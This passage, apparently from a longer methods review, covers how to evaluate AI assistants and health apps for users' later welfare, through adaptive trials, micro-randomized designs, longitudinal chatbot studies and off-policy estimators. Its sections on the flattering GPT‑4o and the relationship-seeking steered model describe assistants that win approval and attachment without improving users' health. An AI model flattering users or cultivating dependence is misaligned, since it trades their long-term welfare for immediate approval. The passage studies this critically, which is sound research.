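Equal randomization keeps assigning people to an option even when early results suggest it is worse. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative now used in a breast cancer trial. Patients first receive an experimental drug suited to their type of tumor. Those who seem to be responding well can go straight to surgery, and the trial randomizes the others to one of the best existing drugs. If that also fails, they receive standard rescue chemotherapy. The outcome is whether any cancer remains at surgery.

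The trial updates its odds by Thompson sampling, which gives an option a higher chance of selection the more likely it is to be the best. For a first-stage drug a, this means the current probability ρ(a) that the drug belongs to the best whole regime. The chance of assigning it is

π(a) = ρ(a)^ψ / Σ ρ(a′)^ψ

where the sum runs over all the drugs on offer and ψ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the odds move. If one of two drugs has an 80% probability of belonging to the best regime, ψ = 1 would send it 80% of patients, ψ = 0.5 would send it 67%, and ψ = 0 would keep the split equal. In simulations, this method improved patients' outcomes during the trial and identified the best regimes about as often as equal randomization did.

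Sequential ignorability still holds, because the odds depend only on recorded data. The method would help an assistant's users less if the outcome took three months to arrive, since many people would have enrolled before the odds could change. Analysts must also allow for changes over time, because later participants receive the favored option more often and may differ from earlier ones. The same difficulty arises when researchers add an option partway through a SMART. *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to borrow information from the earlier participants.

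### Micro-randomized trials

HeartSteps I, a micro-randomized trial, gave 37 inactive adults a wristband that counted their steps and an app that could suggest a short walk or a stretch. Each person had five decision points a day for six weeks, or 210 in total. About 80% of these were eligible for randomization, because the app skipped it if the person was driving, already walking or offline. At each eligible point, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise sent nothing.

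These trials usually measure a near-term outcome, such as steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Each person supplies many comparisons between moments with and without a prompt, so even a small trial can detect an effect. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that HeartSteps prompts tailored to the person's situation immediately increased steps, but that this effect shrank as the study went on.

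The purpose of the suggestions was to build a lasting habit, and near-term steps cannot show whether they did. Researchers could in principle treat the trial as a very long SMART with a single outcome at the end. But 210 choices between two options allow a number of sequences with 64 digits, and the trial had 37 people. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, avoids this problem by changing one decision at a time. For decision point t, the effect is

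τ(t) = E[Y if the app sends a prompt at t] − E[Y if it sends nothing at t]

where Y is the final outcome and the app behaves as it did in the trial at every other decision point. Qian calls this an excursion, since it departs from the trial's own policy once and then returns to it.

To estimate the effect, each person contributes one term for each eligible decision point:

± [Y − m(H)] / P(A | H)

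The sign is plus if the app sent a prompt and minus if it didn't. P(A | H) is the probability of the choice the app made, 0.6 or 0.4 in HeartSteps. m(H) is a prediction of the final outcome from the person's history, and subtracting it removes some of the variation between people. Averaging these terms, with ineligible decision points counted as zero, gives the effect. As with A-learning in an experiment, a poor model for m makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in large samples. In Qian's simulations, the estimates had almost no bias with as few as 30 people.

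The estimated effect of a prompt depends on the mix of prompts in the trial, which matters when prompts become tiresome. Suppose a challenging reply from an assistant raises a user's final score by 4 points, but challenges in two successive conversations lower it by 3 points. If the assistant challenges the user with probability p each time, one more challenge in the middle of the series changes the final score by 4 − 6p on average. The same challenge would therefore add 2.8 points in a trial where p is 0.2, add 1 point where p is 0.5, and subtract 0.8 points where p is 0.8.

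Qian's measure also includes a prompt's effect on later opportunities to help. If a prompt helps on its own but leaves the person less available for later prompts that would also have helped, the lost benefit counts against it. This would be useful for assistants, because a blunt reply may be good advice and still drive the user away. Researchers would have to collect the final outcome from users who left as well as those who stayed.

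Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, using the average daily step count in week 6 as the final outcome. Averaged over the first five weeks, a suggestion raised that count by an estimated 69 steps, with an interval from −107 to 245. A second analysis let the effect change steadily over time. It estimated that the first suggestion added 344 steps a day, with an interval from −74 to 761, and that the effect fell by 3.4 steps at each later decision point. Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more for long-term habits than late ones. This would be plausible if early suggestions start a routine and later ones mostly cause fatigue, but both intervals include zero. It would also be surprising if a single notification added hundreds of steps a day five weeks later.

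### Health systems that learned while running

HeartSteps I used the same probabilities throughout, but later versions used reinforcement learning to decide when to send suggestions. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) describe this system and two others that their team helped run. All three regularly update a model of how people respond and use it to choose the next action. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest activity, based on the person's recent movement and how many suggestions they have already had. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a message about brushing teeth, using data from an electric toothbrush. MiWaves makes a similar decision for young adults trying to use less cannabis.

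All three ran in registered clinical trials, but that doesn't show that the algorithms learned anything useful. People in such a trial might improve because they received prompts, or because they knew someone was counting their steps. To find out whether the learning helped, researchers need a comparison group that receives the same prompts on a fixed or random schedule. Ghosh and colleagues focus on how to build and record such systems, not on whether the learned rules beat fixed ones.

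Their practical advice still applies to assistants. They recommend testing candidate algorithms in a simulation built from earlier participants' data, and keeping logs detailed enough to replay any decision. If the algorithm learns, the logs must also record the probability of each action at the time of the decision, because that probability changes with every update and later analyses depend on it.

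The DIAMANTE trial used reinforcement learning to choose messages for people managing diabetes. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) credit the trial with showing that this can improve engagement over time. Engagement may be necessary for such a program to work, but it does not measure health, and a system can raise it without making anyone better off.

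Piette and colleagues' 2022 trial of care for chronic back pain did measure delayed outcomes. Neuroscience News reports that it randomized 278 patients in the health system for US veterans to two forms of cognitive behavioral therapy, each lasting ten weeks. One group was offered a 45-minute phone session with a therapist every week. The other group reported their symptoms in short automated calls every day, and each week an algorithm chose between a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message from a therapist. The trial put 1.4 patients in the algorithm's group for every one in the other, to give the algorithm more data.

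The main outcome was a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. Compared with the standard therapy group, the learning group scored 0.72 points lower at three months (interval −2.06 to 0.62) and 1.24 points lower at six months (interval −2.48 to 0). These results showed that the learned allocation was not meaningfully worse than standard therapy. At six months, 37% of the learning group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard therapy group. The learning program also used less than half as much of the therapists' time, and 82% of its patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those in standard therapy.

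The trial compared a learned rule with a fixed one, but the groups also differed in other ways. Only the learning group received daily calls, and only that group could have short or automated sessions. A fixed schedule with the same calls, perhaps with long sessions at first and short ones later, might have worked just as well. The results don't isolate the effect of learning, but they support the package as a whole, and its clearest benefit is the saving in therapists' time.

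The algorithm in this trial did not learn from the delayed outcome either. Its protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, describes a plan to adjust patients' care using their daily feedback, including step counts from a pedometer. The researchers used the disability scores at three and six months only to judge the result. An assistant could likewise learn from a quick signal, while its developers use a slower measure to check whether this improved users' long-term welfare.

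The same approach has since spread to opioid misuse. Veeva's *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, a copy of a registry entry, describes a planned trial with 600 emergency patients. An algorithm would choose between automated motivational messages and a 20-minute phone session with a therapist for half of them, and the other half would receive enhanced usual care. This comparison could show whether the program works, but again could not separate the effect of the algorithm's learning from the effects of the calls and the therapy.

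### Messages from a bandit and a language model

The systems described so far mostly chose among messages or sessions that people had prepared in advance. Hofer and colleagues tested messages written by a language model. Of 93 people who enrolled, mostly university students, 54 took part actively. Every day for four weeks, they answered questions about their mood and confidence, wrote a few lines about their day, and received one message encouraging physical activity. Each message used one of four techniques: prompting people to track their own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the costs of inactivity, or comparing them with others.

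The study randomized how the message was produced each day, so it could compare the approaches within the same person. Some messages were fixed templates, with the technique chosen either at random or by a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which action earns the highest immediate reward in a given situation. The reward was the person's rating of how helpful the message was, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, wrote other messages and personalized them using what the person had written that day.

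| How the study chose the technique and wrote the message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed template | 2.62 |
| Technique chosen by the bandit, fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model chose the technique and wrote the message | 3.79 |
| The same, with the person's recent history | 3.89 |
| Technique chosen by the bandit, message written by the language model | 3.79 |

The random and bandit versions used the same templates, so comparing them is a clean test of the learned rule. The bandit's advantage was 0.14 points, well within the range expected by chance, and it disappeared after adjustment for mood, technique and other factors. The bandit also had no detectable benefit when the language model wrote the messages. But each version of the bandit had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from, spread over four techniques, so the study provides little evidence about what it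 might learn from more data.

The language model's advantage of about one point is much clearer, but its cause is uncertain. People were annoyed that the templates could not respond to what they had written. One person described writing a whole paragraph and then being told to note how many minutes they had walked. Song and colleagues, who analyzed the same study, add that the language model's messages were longer, which may have made them seem more personal regardless of their content.

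The ratings also measure immediate approval, the signal that preference-based training already uses. The study's only delayed outcome was a questionnaire about motivation to exercise, given at the beginning and again after 30 days. The researchers could match the two sets of answers for only 28 people. They reported less guilt about not exercising, but agreed more that exercise is a waste of time, and neither change was significant after correction for the number of questions. The second questionnaire fell during final exams. Even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to one approach, because everyone had received a mixture of all five.

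A bandit would handle delayed effects poorly even with plenty of data, because it treats each decision as separate. In the romance example, a bandit that learned from the user's state in week 4 would start with reassurance, the worse first reply.

### SMARTs compared with A/B tests

Technology companies usually improve their products through A/B tests, which randomize each user once between two versions. *Simulating A/B testing versus SMART designs for LLM-driven patient engagement* (Basu, Schillinger and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with a SMART in a simulated health program. The program tried to persuade people to book overdue preventive care, first with text messages written by a language model, then with voice calls by a language model, and finally with human callers. The SMART randomized people again at later steps if they had not responded. The A/B approach used three separate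 tests with the same total number of patients.

Basu and colleagues examined how often each design detected differences in an effect between groups of patients. With 1,000 patients and the largest differences they tried, the SMART detected a difference related to chronic disease 97% of the time, compared with 29% for the A/B tests. The A/B tests did better for age (25% to 7%) and for race and ethnicity (26% to 15%), although the paper's text describes the SMART as ahead for race and ethnicity. The SMART did much better for chronic disease because the patients who differed in this way were concentrated in the last step, among people whom the earlier messages had failed to reach.

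Both designs also found nonexistent differences too often, about 9% to 13% of the time for age and disease and 23% to 28% for race and ethnicity, when the rate should have been 5%. In one scenario, the SMART cost $17.90 for each additional patient who responded, compared with $128.10 for the A/B tests. These results depend on the assumptions in Basu and colleagues' simulation, which measured whether patients engaged, not whether their health improved. The results are a reason to prefer a SMART when the main question is what to do for people whom the first approach did not help.

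### Randomizing a general-purpose assistant

Neither of these studies is a SMART of a general-purpose assistant. Basu and colleagues simulated their patients. Hofer and colleagues randomized real messages, but each day's randomization did not depend on how people had responded to earlier messages, and users could not reply to the messages. A SMART for an assistant could follow the design of the romance example. With the user's consent, each randomization would select an instruction for the model to follow whenever the user raised the subject over the next several weeks.

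A micro-randomized trial would randomize the instruction anew for each conversation. This gives many more comparisons per user and suits small choices, such as whether to end a reply with a question. It suits the romance case less well because the harm that Anderson and colleagues describe comes from repeated reassurance. Adding or removing one reassuring reply may make almost no difference, even if weekly reassurance does real damage, so an excursion effect close to zero would be correct but misleading. A SMART that held the instruction constant for weeks would be more likely to detect the damage.

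Either design could skip the randomization when a user seemed to be in crisis, as HeartSteps did when people were driving.

The learned regime would then need its own trial, and the back-pain study suggests which groups to include. Comparing the regime with the ordinary assistant would show whether it helps users, but some of the benefit might come from regularly asking them how they were doing. A third group could receive the same questions and a simple fixed rule, such as reassuring the user once and suggesting a talk if the worry returns. If the learned regime did no better than that rule, developers could use the rule and avoid the expense of learning a new regime for each model.

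## Longitudinal trials of AI assistants

Most of the longer trials of AI assistants randomize each person once, to a particular assistant, a style of reply or a period without AI, and then follow them for days, weeks or months. This design is simpler than repeated randomization, and several teams have used it with general-purpose models and ordinary users. Such trials can show whether people like an assistant as much after weeks of use as they did at first, and whether an assistant they like benefits them.

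### A dial for friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people respond over a month to an assistant that tries to befriend them. They wanted to vary this behavior by degrees, in a way users could not easily override by asking the model to act differently. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the replies more relationship-seeking when added to these representations and less so when subtracted.

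A multiplier, λ, ranged from −1 to +1 and controlled how relationship-seeking the model (Llama-3.1-70B) was. At +1, the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and expressed personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking behavior rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

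In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one of five versions of a model. Each person talked to the same version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Many of the study's 3,534 participants therefore had hardly any exposure. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomize people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

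### How the early advantage shrank

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the assistant was on scales from 0 to 100. They answered questions about their attachment to it each week, and completed health questionnaires before and after the month. The table compares the versions with λ above zero to those with λ below zero.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
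|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (interval −1.9 to 2.3) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
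| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The fall from 11 points to 4 is direct evidence that early ratings overstate later approval. Largely the same people answered the same question about the same assistant each time, so a change of raters or wording cannot explain the fall. General boredom with the study cannot explain it either, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Preference-based training relies on judgments much like those from the first conversation. A developer who used those judgments would have expected an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

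The early ratings overstated how much more engaging people would find the friendlier versions by the end of the trial. People still preferred those versions at the end, so a developer who picked the higher-rated style would have made the same choice at either time. The error matters when friendliness has a drawback. For example, if it made the advice worse by an amount the developer valued at six points, the developer would choose the friendly style based on the first day's ratings but not the last day's. At the observed rates, the gap would have closed after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too early to test this.

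The results also depend on what raters are asked. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two styles throughout the month, so a developer who asked only about helpfulness would not have overstated either style's advantage.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, not far below the most appealing one. Training on immediate ratings would push models in this direction, but the trend alone cannot show that it did.

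### Attachment without better health

Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same period, they felt less and less understood by the assistant. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern known from addiction research, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

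They classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern combines two trends in a person's ratings and is not a diagnosis of dependence, and some people will have fitted it by chance. The study also tested behavior by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the assistant. Overall, 44% did so, but the average rate did not differ detectably between the two styles.

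The researchers measured health by combining established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into an emotional score and a social score. They report differences in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.1 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Neither score differed detectably between the styles, and the narrow intervals rule out all but small effects over four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded. Their advantage in engagement shrank but remained at the end of the month, without a detectable improvement in either health score.

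The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed policy had improved, while those who discussed emotional matters were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but this relies on the comparison with people who had only one conversation, which was not randomized.

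### Flattery kept its appeal

An assistant's appeal sometimes lasts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT‑4o, or to no AI. Those given an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do harm in these cases.

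People in the flattering group felt more understood than those in the neutral and challenging groups. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster than in the neutral group, whereas the equivalent feeling declined in Kirk's trial. This may be because the two assistants were friendly in different ways. Kirk's model talked about its own supposed feelings and experiences, and the novelty of that may wear off sooner than the pleasure of hearing that one is right. The measures also differed, since Kirk's weekly score combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the assistant. Whatever the reason, asking Ibrahim's participants to rate the assistant again after three weeks would not have corrected the preference for flattery.

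The flattering group was less satisfied with real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also came closer to treating the assistant as the equal of friends and family for personal advice. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood over the study did not differ from that of the other groups with an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant makes human company less satisfying by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, while the gap in the flattering group was only 0.13. The researchers planned the analysis of social satisfaction in advance but as an exploratory one, so the result needs confirmation in another trial.

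In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, without labels, and chose which one they wanted to keep talking to. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for Anderson and colleagues' proposal to let users opt in to a coach that challenges them. If people choose after a few minutes of conversation, many who might benefit from a coach will probably choose something else.

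### Advice that people follow

An assistant can change what people do without improving how they feel. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults each talk to GPT‑4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight conditions that varied the model's instructions and what it knew about the person. A control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of the participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

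By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 60% followed advice even when an automated grader rated the stakes as high. The two groups were equally likely to feel that the advice had helped. People who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combination of several well-being questionnaires immediately afterwards, but there was no detectable difference at follow-up (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

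People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues point out that motivated people may be both more likely to act on advice and more likely to feel better anyway. The trial randomized the conversation, but participants chose whether to follow the advice, so it cannot show whether following it helped. A developer who measured success by whether users followed advice would have judged the assistant effective, without a gain in well-being to support that judgment.

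Another limitation is that the comparison group also talked to an assistant, about hobbies, so the trial cannot show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. The researchers also added a filter for harmful advice, relied on participants' reports of what they had done, and studied a single conversation with each participant. Weekly conversations about the same romantic relationship might affect someone quite differently.

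Giving the assistant more information about the user had only modest effects. When Luettgau's model had access to personal information, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Their well-being at follow-up was also 0.05 points higher, but no higher than in the hobby group. In Kirk's trial, memory of earlier conversations made the assistant seem slightly more like a friend, but did not affect people's health or how much they liked the assistant.

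*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalization. The researchers asked 992 people to talk with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no information between conversations, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. The two kinds of personalization led to some differences in what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. But repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed. Everyone had the same number of conversations, so the finding about repeated use is based on changes over time, with no randomized group that used the assistant less. The trial was also short, and none of its main questions concerned welfare.

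### Using an assistant or doing without

Comparisons between two styles of assistant provide little evidence about whether people would be better off with no assistant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants, assigning each person to either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

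Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the abstention ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. In written answers, some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. Participants' emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change detectably. Feelings of competence and autonomy differed between the groups only at the later follow-up, so a study that stopped measuring after 14 days would have missed this difference.

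These effects are small, and several features of the trial make them uncertain. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the abstention period, compared with only 74% of the one-day group. This could distort the comparison if loneliness influenced who dropped out, although Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in, and may have made an effort to be sociable because they had given something up. The trial admitted only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which excluded anyone who valued it more. About a fifth of the two-week group who finished the survey had used an assistant during the abstention, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

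Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomized 486 students at three US institutions to receive an app called Flourish or wait for it. The app's chatbot asks how the user feels, talks it through and suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise or complimenting someone. After six weeks, the students with the app scored a third of a standard deviation higher on positive mood. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved. The trial detected no effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood.

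The p-values for the main improvements fell between 0.02 and 0.04, and few of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and a third advised it and held shares. The students reported their own use of the app, and only 43% used it as often as instructed throughout the study. About a quarter of each group had left by week six. The control group received nothing new, so taking part in a program could account for some of the benefit, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge.

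The longest trial tested Rosie, a chatbot for new and expectant mothers. Gallagher (2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*) reports that a team led by Norell randomized 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie or a monthly children's book club and followed them for a year. Rosie mainly provides information. It answers questions and offers videos, daily health tips and a discussion forum (*Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers*).

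After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a depression scale from 0 to 27 (interval −1.05 to 0.59). Neither these scores nor emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception use or sleep differed detectably between the groups. Among women pregnant at enrollment, those with the chatbot reported 40% more pregnancy complications. The researchers could not tell whether this difference reflected chance, greater awareness of symptoms or something else, and it did not appear in their analyses covering the whole year.

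Almost everyone in the chatbot group asked at least one question, but participants earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so their engagement is not good evidence that they valued the chatbot. A smaller pilot, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), followed 30 women for three months. It found that they used a Spanish version a great deal, described it as useful and supportive, and showed some signs of lower anxiety and stress. The year-long trial does not refute the pilot, because the versions and populations differ, but enthusiasm in a pilot is not enough to predict a lasting benefit.

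### Why the results differ

Trials in patients can look much more favorable. Gallagher contrasts Rosie with Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment that Heinz and colleagues built and tested in 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 points in a group waiting for access.

| Assistant | Participants | Comparison | Later welfare |
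|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking model | General public | Relationship-avoiding model | No detectable difference in health |
| GPT‑4o discussing a problem | General public | GPT‑4o discussing hobbies | No detectable difference in well-being |
| Flattering GPT‑4o | General public | Neutral GPT‑4o | Lower social satisfaction, similar mood |
| ChatGPT and similar assistants | Regular users | Two weeks without them | Slightly more loneliness, similar mood |
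| Flourish | Students | No app | Better positive mood, slightly less loneliness |
| Rosie | New and expectant mothers | Book club | No detectable difference in anxiety or depression |
| Therabot | People with clinical symptoms | Waiting list | Less depression |

The participants' starting point may explain much of the contrast between the Rosie and Therabot results. At the start of the Rosie trial, the median scores were 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, which left little room for improvement. The comparison groups matter as well. People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, whereas Norell's control group in the Rosie trial received books every month and could contact the study's staff. The researchers noted that this may have narrowed the difference between the groups. A third possible reason is that Therabot provided treatment, while Rosie provided information.

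The difference in loneliness is more likely to come from the products. Flourish encourages people to contact others, while a general assistant can replace asking a colleague or relative for help. The same technology might therefore reduce or increase loneliness, depending on the product. However, both effects were small, and participants in both trials knew which group they were in.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a trial appears to find an effect. Zhao's participants became less lonely but didn't report a better emotional state, and Cachia's reported more positive mood but no less negative mood. If either team had used only one of these measures, it could have reported a clear benefit or none, depending on which it used. The trials of general-purpose assistants found little difference in general mood and well-being, and the effects they did find were mostly on people's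 social lives. Developers who want to train for later welfare should therefore include social measures from the start.

The trials do not rule out lasting benefits from assistants. Kirk, Luettgau, Ibrahim and Cachia all tested models from 2024, none of which had been trained on how users fared weeks later. The year-long trial of Rosie did not test such training either. Purpose-built products may continue to do better with people who need them. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes another favorable trial, whose investigators see such an agent mainly as a supplement to other care or as early help.

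### What a single assignment can show

Randomizing people once gives an unbiased estimate of an average effect, provided that dropout does not distort it:

E[Y(new)] − E[Y(comparison)]

Here Y(new) and Y(comparison) are a person's potential outcomes with the new assistant and with the alternative. This is the right quantity for deciding whether to replace one complete assistant or finished regime with another for everyone.

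A small average effect can hide large benefits from choosing well at each step. In the romance example, always reassuring the user and always challenging them led to almost the same average score, but adapting the second reply to the user's state led to a much higher one. A trial that compared only the two constant styles would suggest that style hardly matters. Kirk's trial found no difference in health, which could likewise mean that friendliness has no effect on anyone's health, or that it helps some people at some moments and harms others.

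Researchers can look for some of these differences by comparing groups defined before the trial begins. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks. Cachia and colleagues found no reliable differences by demographics or initial mental health. In Zhao's trial, abstention reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. These checks are much less sensitive than the main comparison, because a trial large enough to detect an average effect is usually too small to detect how that effect varies.

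Even a very large trial of this kind could not show when to change the assistant's style. Kirk's results suggest a regime that starts out warm and becomes more businesslike after two weeks, once the novelty has faded. But nobody in the trial received that sequence, so overlap fails and the data cannot show how people would have fared under it. Comparing participants by how attached they had become after two weeks would not solve the problem, because the assistant's style had already influenced their attachment. To test the regime, the researchers would have had to randomize the dial setting again after two weeks.

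## Estimating a new policy from old conversations

Running a new trial for every promising regime would be slow because the outcomes are delayed. Off-policy estimation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a different policy would have performed. This is attractive for assistants because providers already hold huge numbers of conversations. But conversation logs don't record how people fared later, so the provider must also have followed up with at least some of those users.

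### Reweighting old records

Suppose 800 users took part in the romance study, and the developer wants to evaluate its best regime, which challenges everyone first, then reassures users who are progressing and challenges those who are stuck. The study chose each user's two replies by coin toss, so each reply had an even chance of matching the regime. About 200 users therefore received both replies the regime would have given them, and their average score estimates the regime's value, which is 63.0.

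Importance weighting extends this idea to old policies that favored some actions and to new policies that choose partly at random. Write μ for the old policy and π for the new one. A person's importance weight is the probability of their recorded actions under the new policy divided by the probability of those actions under the old one:

W = [π(A₁ | H₁) · π(A₂ | H₂)] / [μ(A₁ | H₁) · μ(A₂ | H₂)]

A user whose replies match the regime has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The estimate is the average over all n people:

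(1/n) Σ W · Y

If the developer knows μ, this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples, but the estimate from any one sample can still be off. For example, if 212 users happen to match instead of 200, and their scores still average 63, the estimate is 66.8.

The self-normalized version divides by the total weight instead of the number of people:

Σ W · Y / Σ W

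This gives 63 no matter how many users match. It has a small bias, which disappears as the data grow, and much less variance than the plain average. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 among users in the same situation, its standard error is 1.5 points instead of 4.1. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also value its stability. Because it is a true weighted average, it can never fall outside the range of scores in the data.

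A third version, the per-decision estimator, suits outcomes that arrive in installments. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write it (leaving out discounting) as

Σ over t of W₁:ₜ · Yₜ

where Yₜ is the part of the outcome that arrives after decision t and W₁:ₜ covers only the actions up to that point. A result from just before the second reply needs only the weight for the first, since the second reply can't have affected it. This reduces the variance if the developer counts early results as part of welfare. If the only outcome is life satisfaction in week 12, the formula is the same as the plain average and nothing improves.

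All three versions need sequential ignorability and overlap, as Q-learning does. An unrecorded cause of both the reply and the outcome would bias them.

### Adding a model of the outcome

The developer could avoid weights by fitting a regression that predicts the outcome under the new policy and averaging its predictions. Jiang and Li point out that this estimate usually has low variance, but that a regression of the wrong form introduces a bias that is hard to measure from the data.

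The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weights to correct its errors. For two decision points, it works backward from the outcome:

D₂ = V̂₂(H₂) + ρ₂ · [Y − Q̂₂(H₂, A₂)]

D₁ = V̂₁(H₁) + ρ₁ · [D₂ − Q̂₁(H₁, A₁)]

Here ρ is the probability ratio for a single decision. Q̂ is the predicted outcome if the new policy makes all later choices, and V̂ is the predicted outcome if it also makes the current one. The estimate is the average of D₁ over everyone in the data.

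For a user who received a challenge, made progress, then received reassurance and scored 80, the model predicted 70 at the second decision point, so D₂ = 70 + 2 × (80 − 70) = 90. It predicted 63 at the first, so D₁ = 63 + 2 × (90 − 63) = 117. A user who received reassurance in week 0 departed from the regime immediately, so they contribute the prediction of 63. Individual values can lie well outside the 0–100 scale, but they average out to the right answer.

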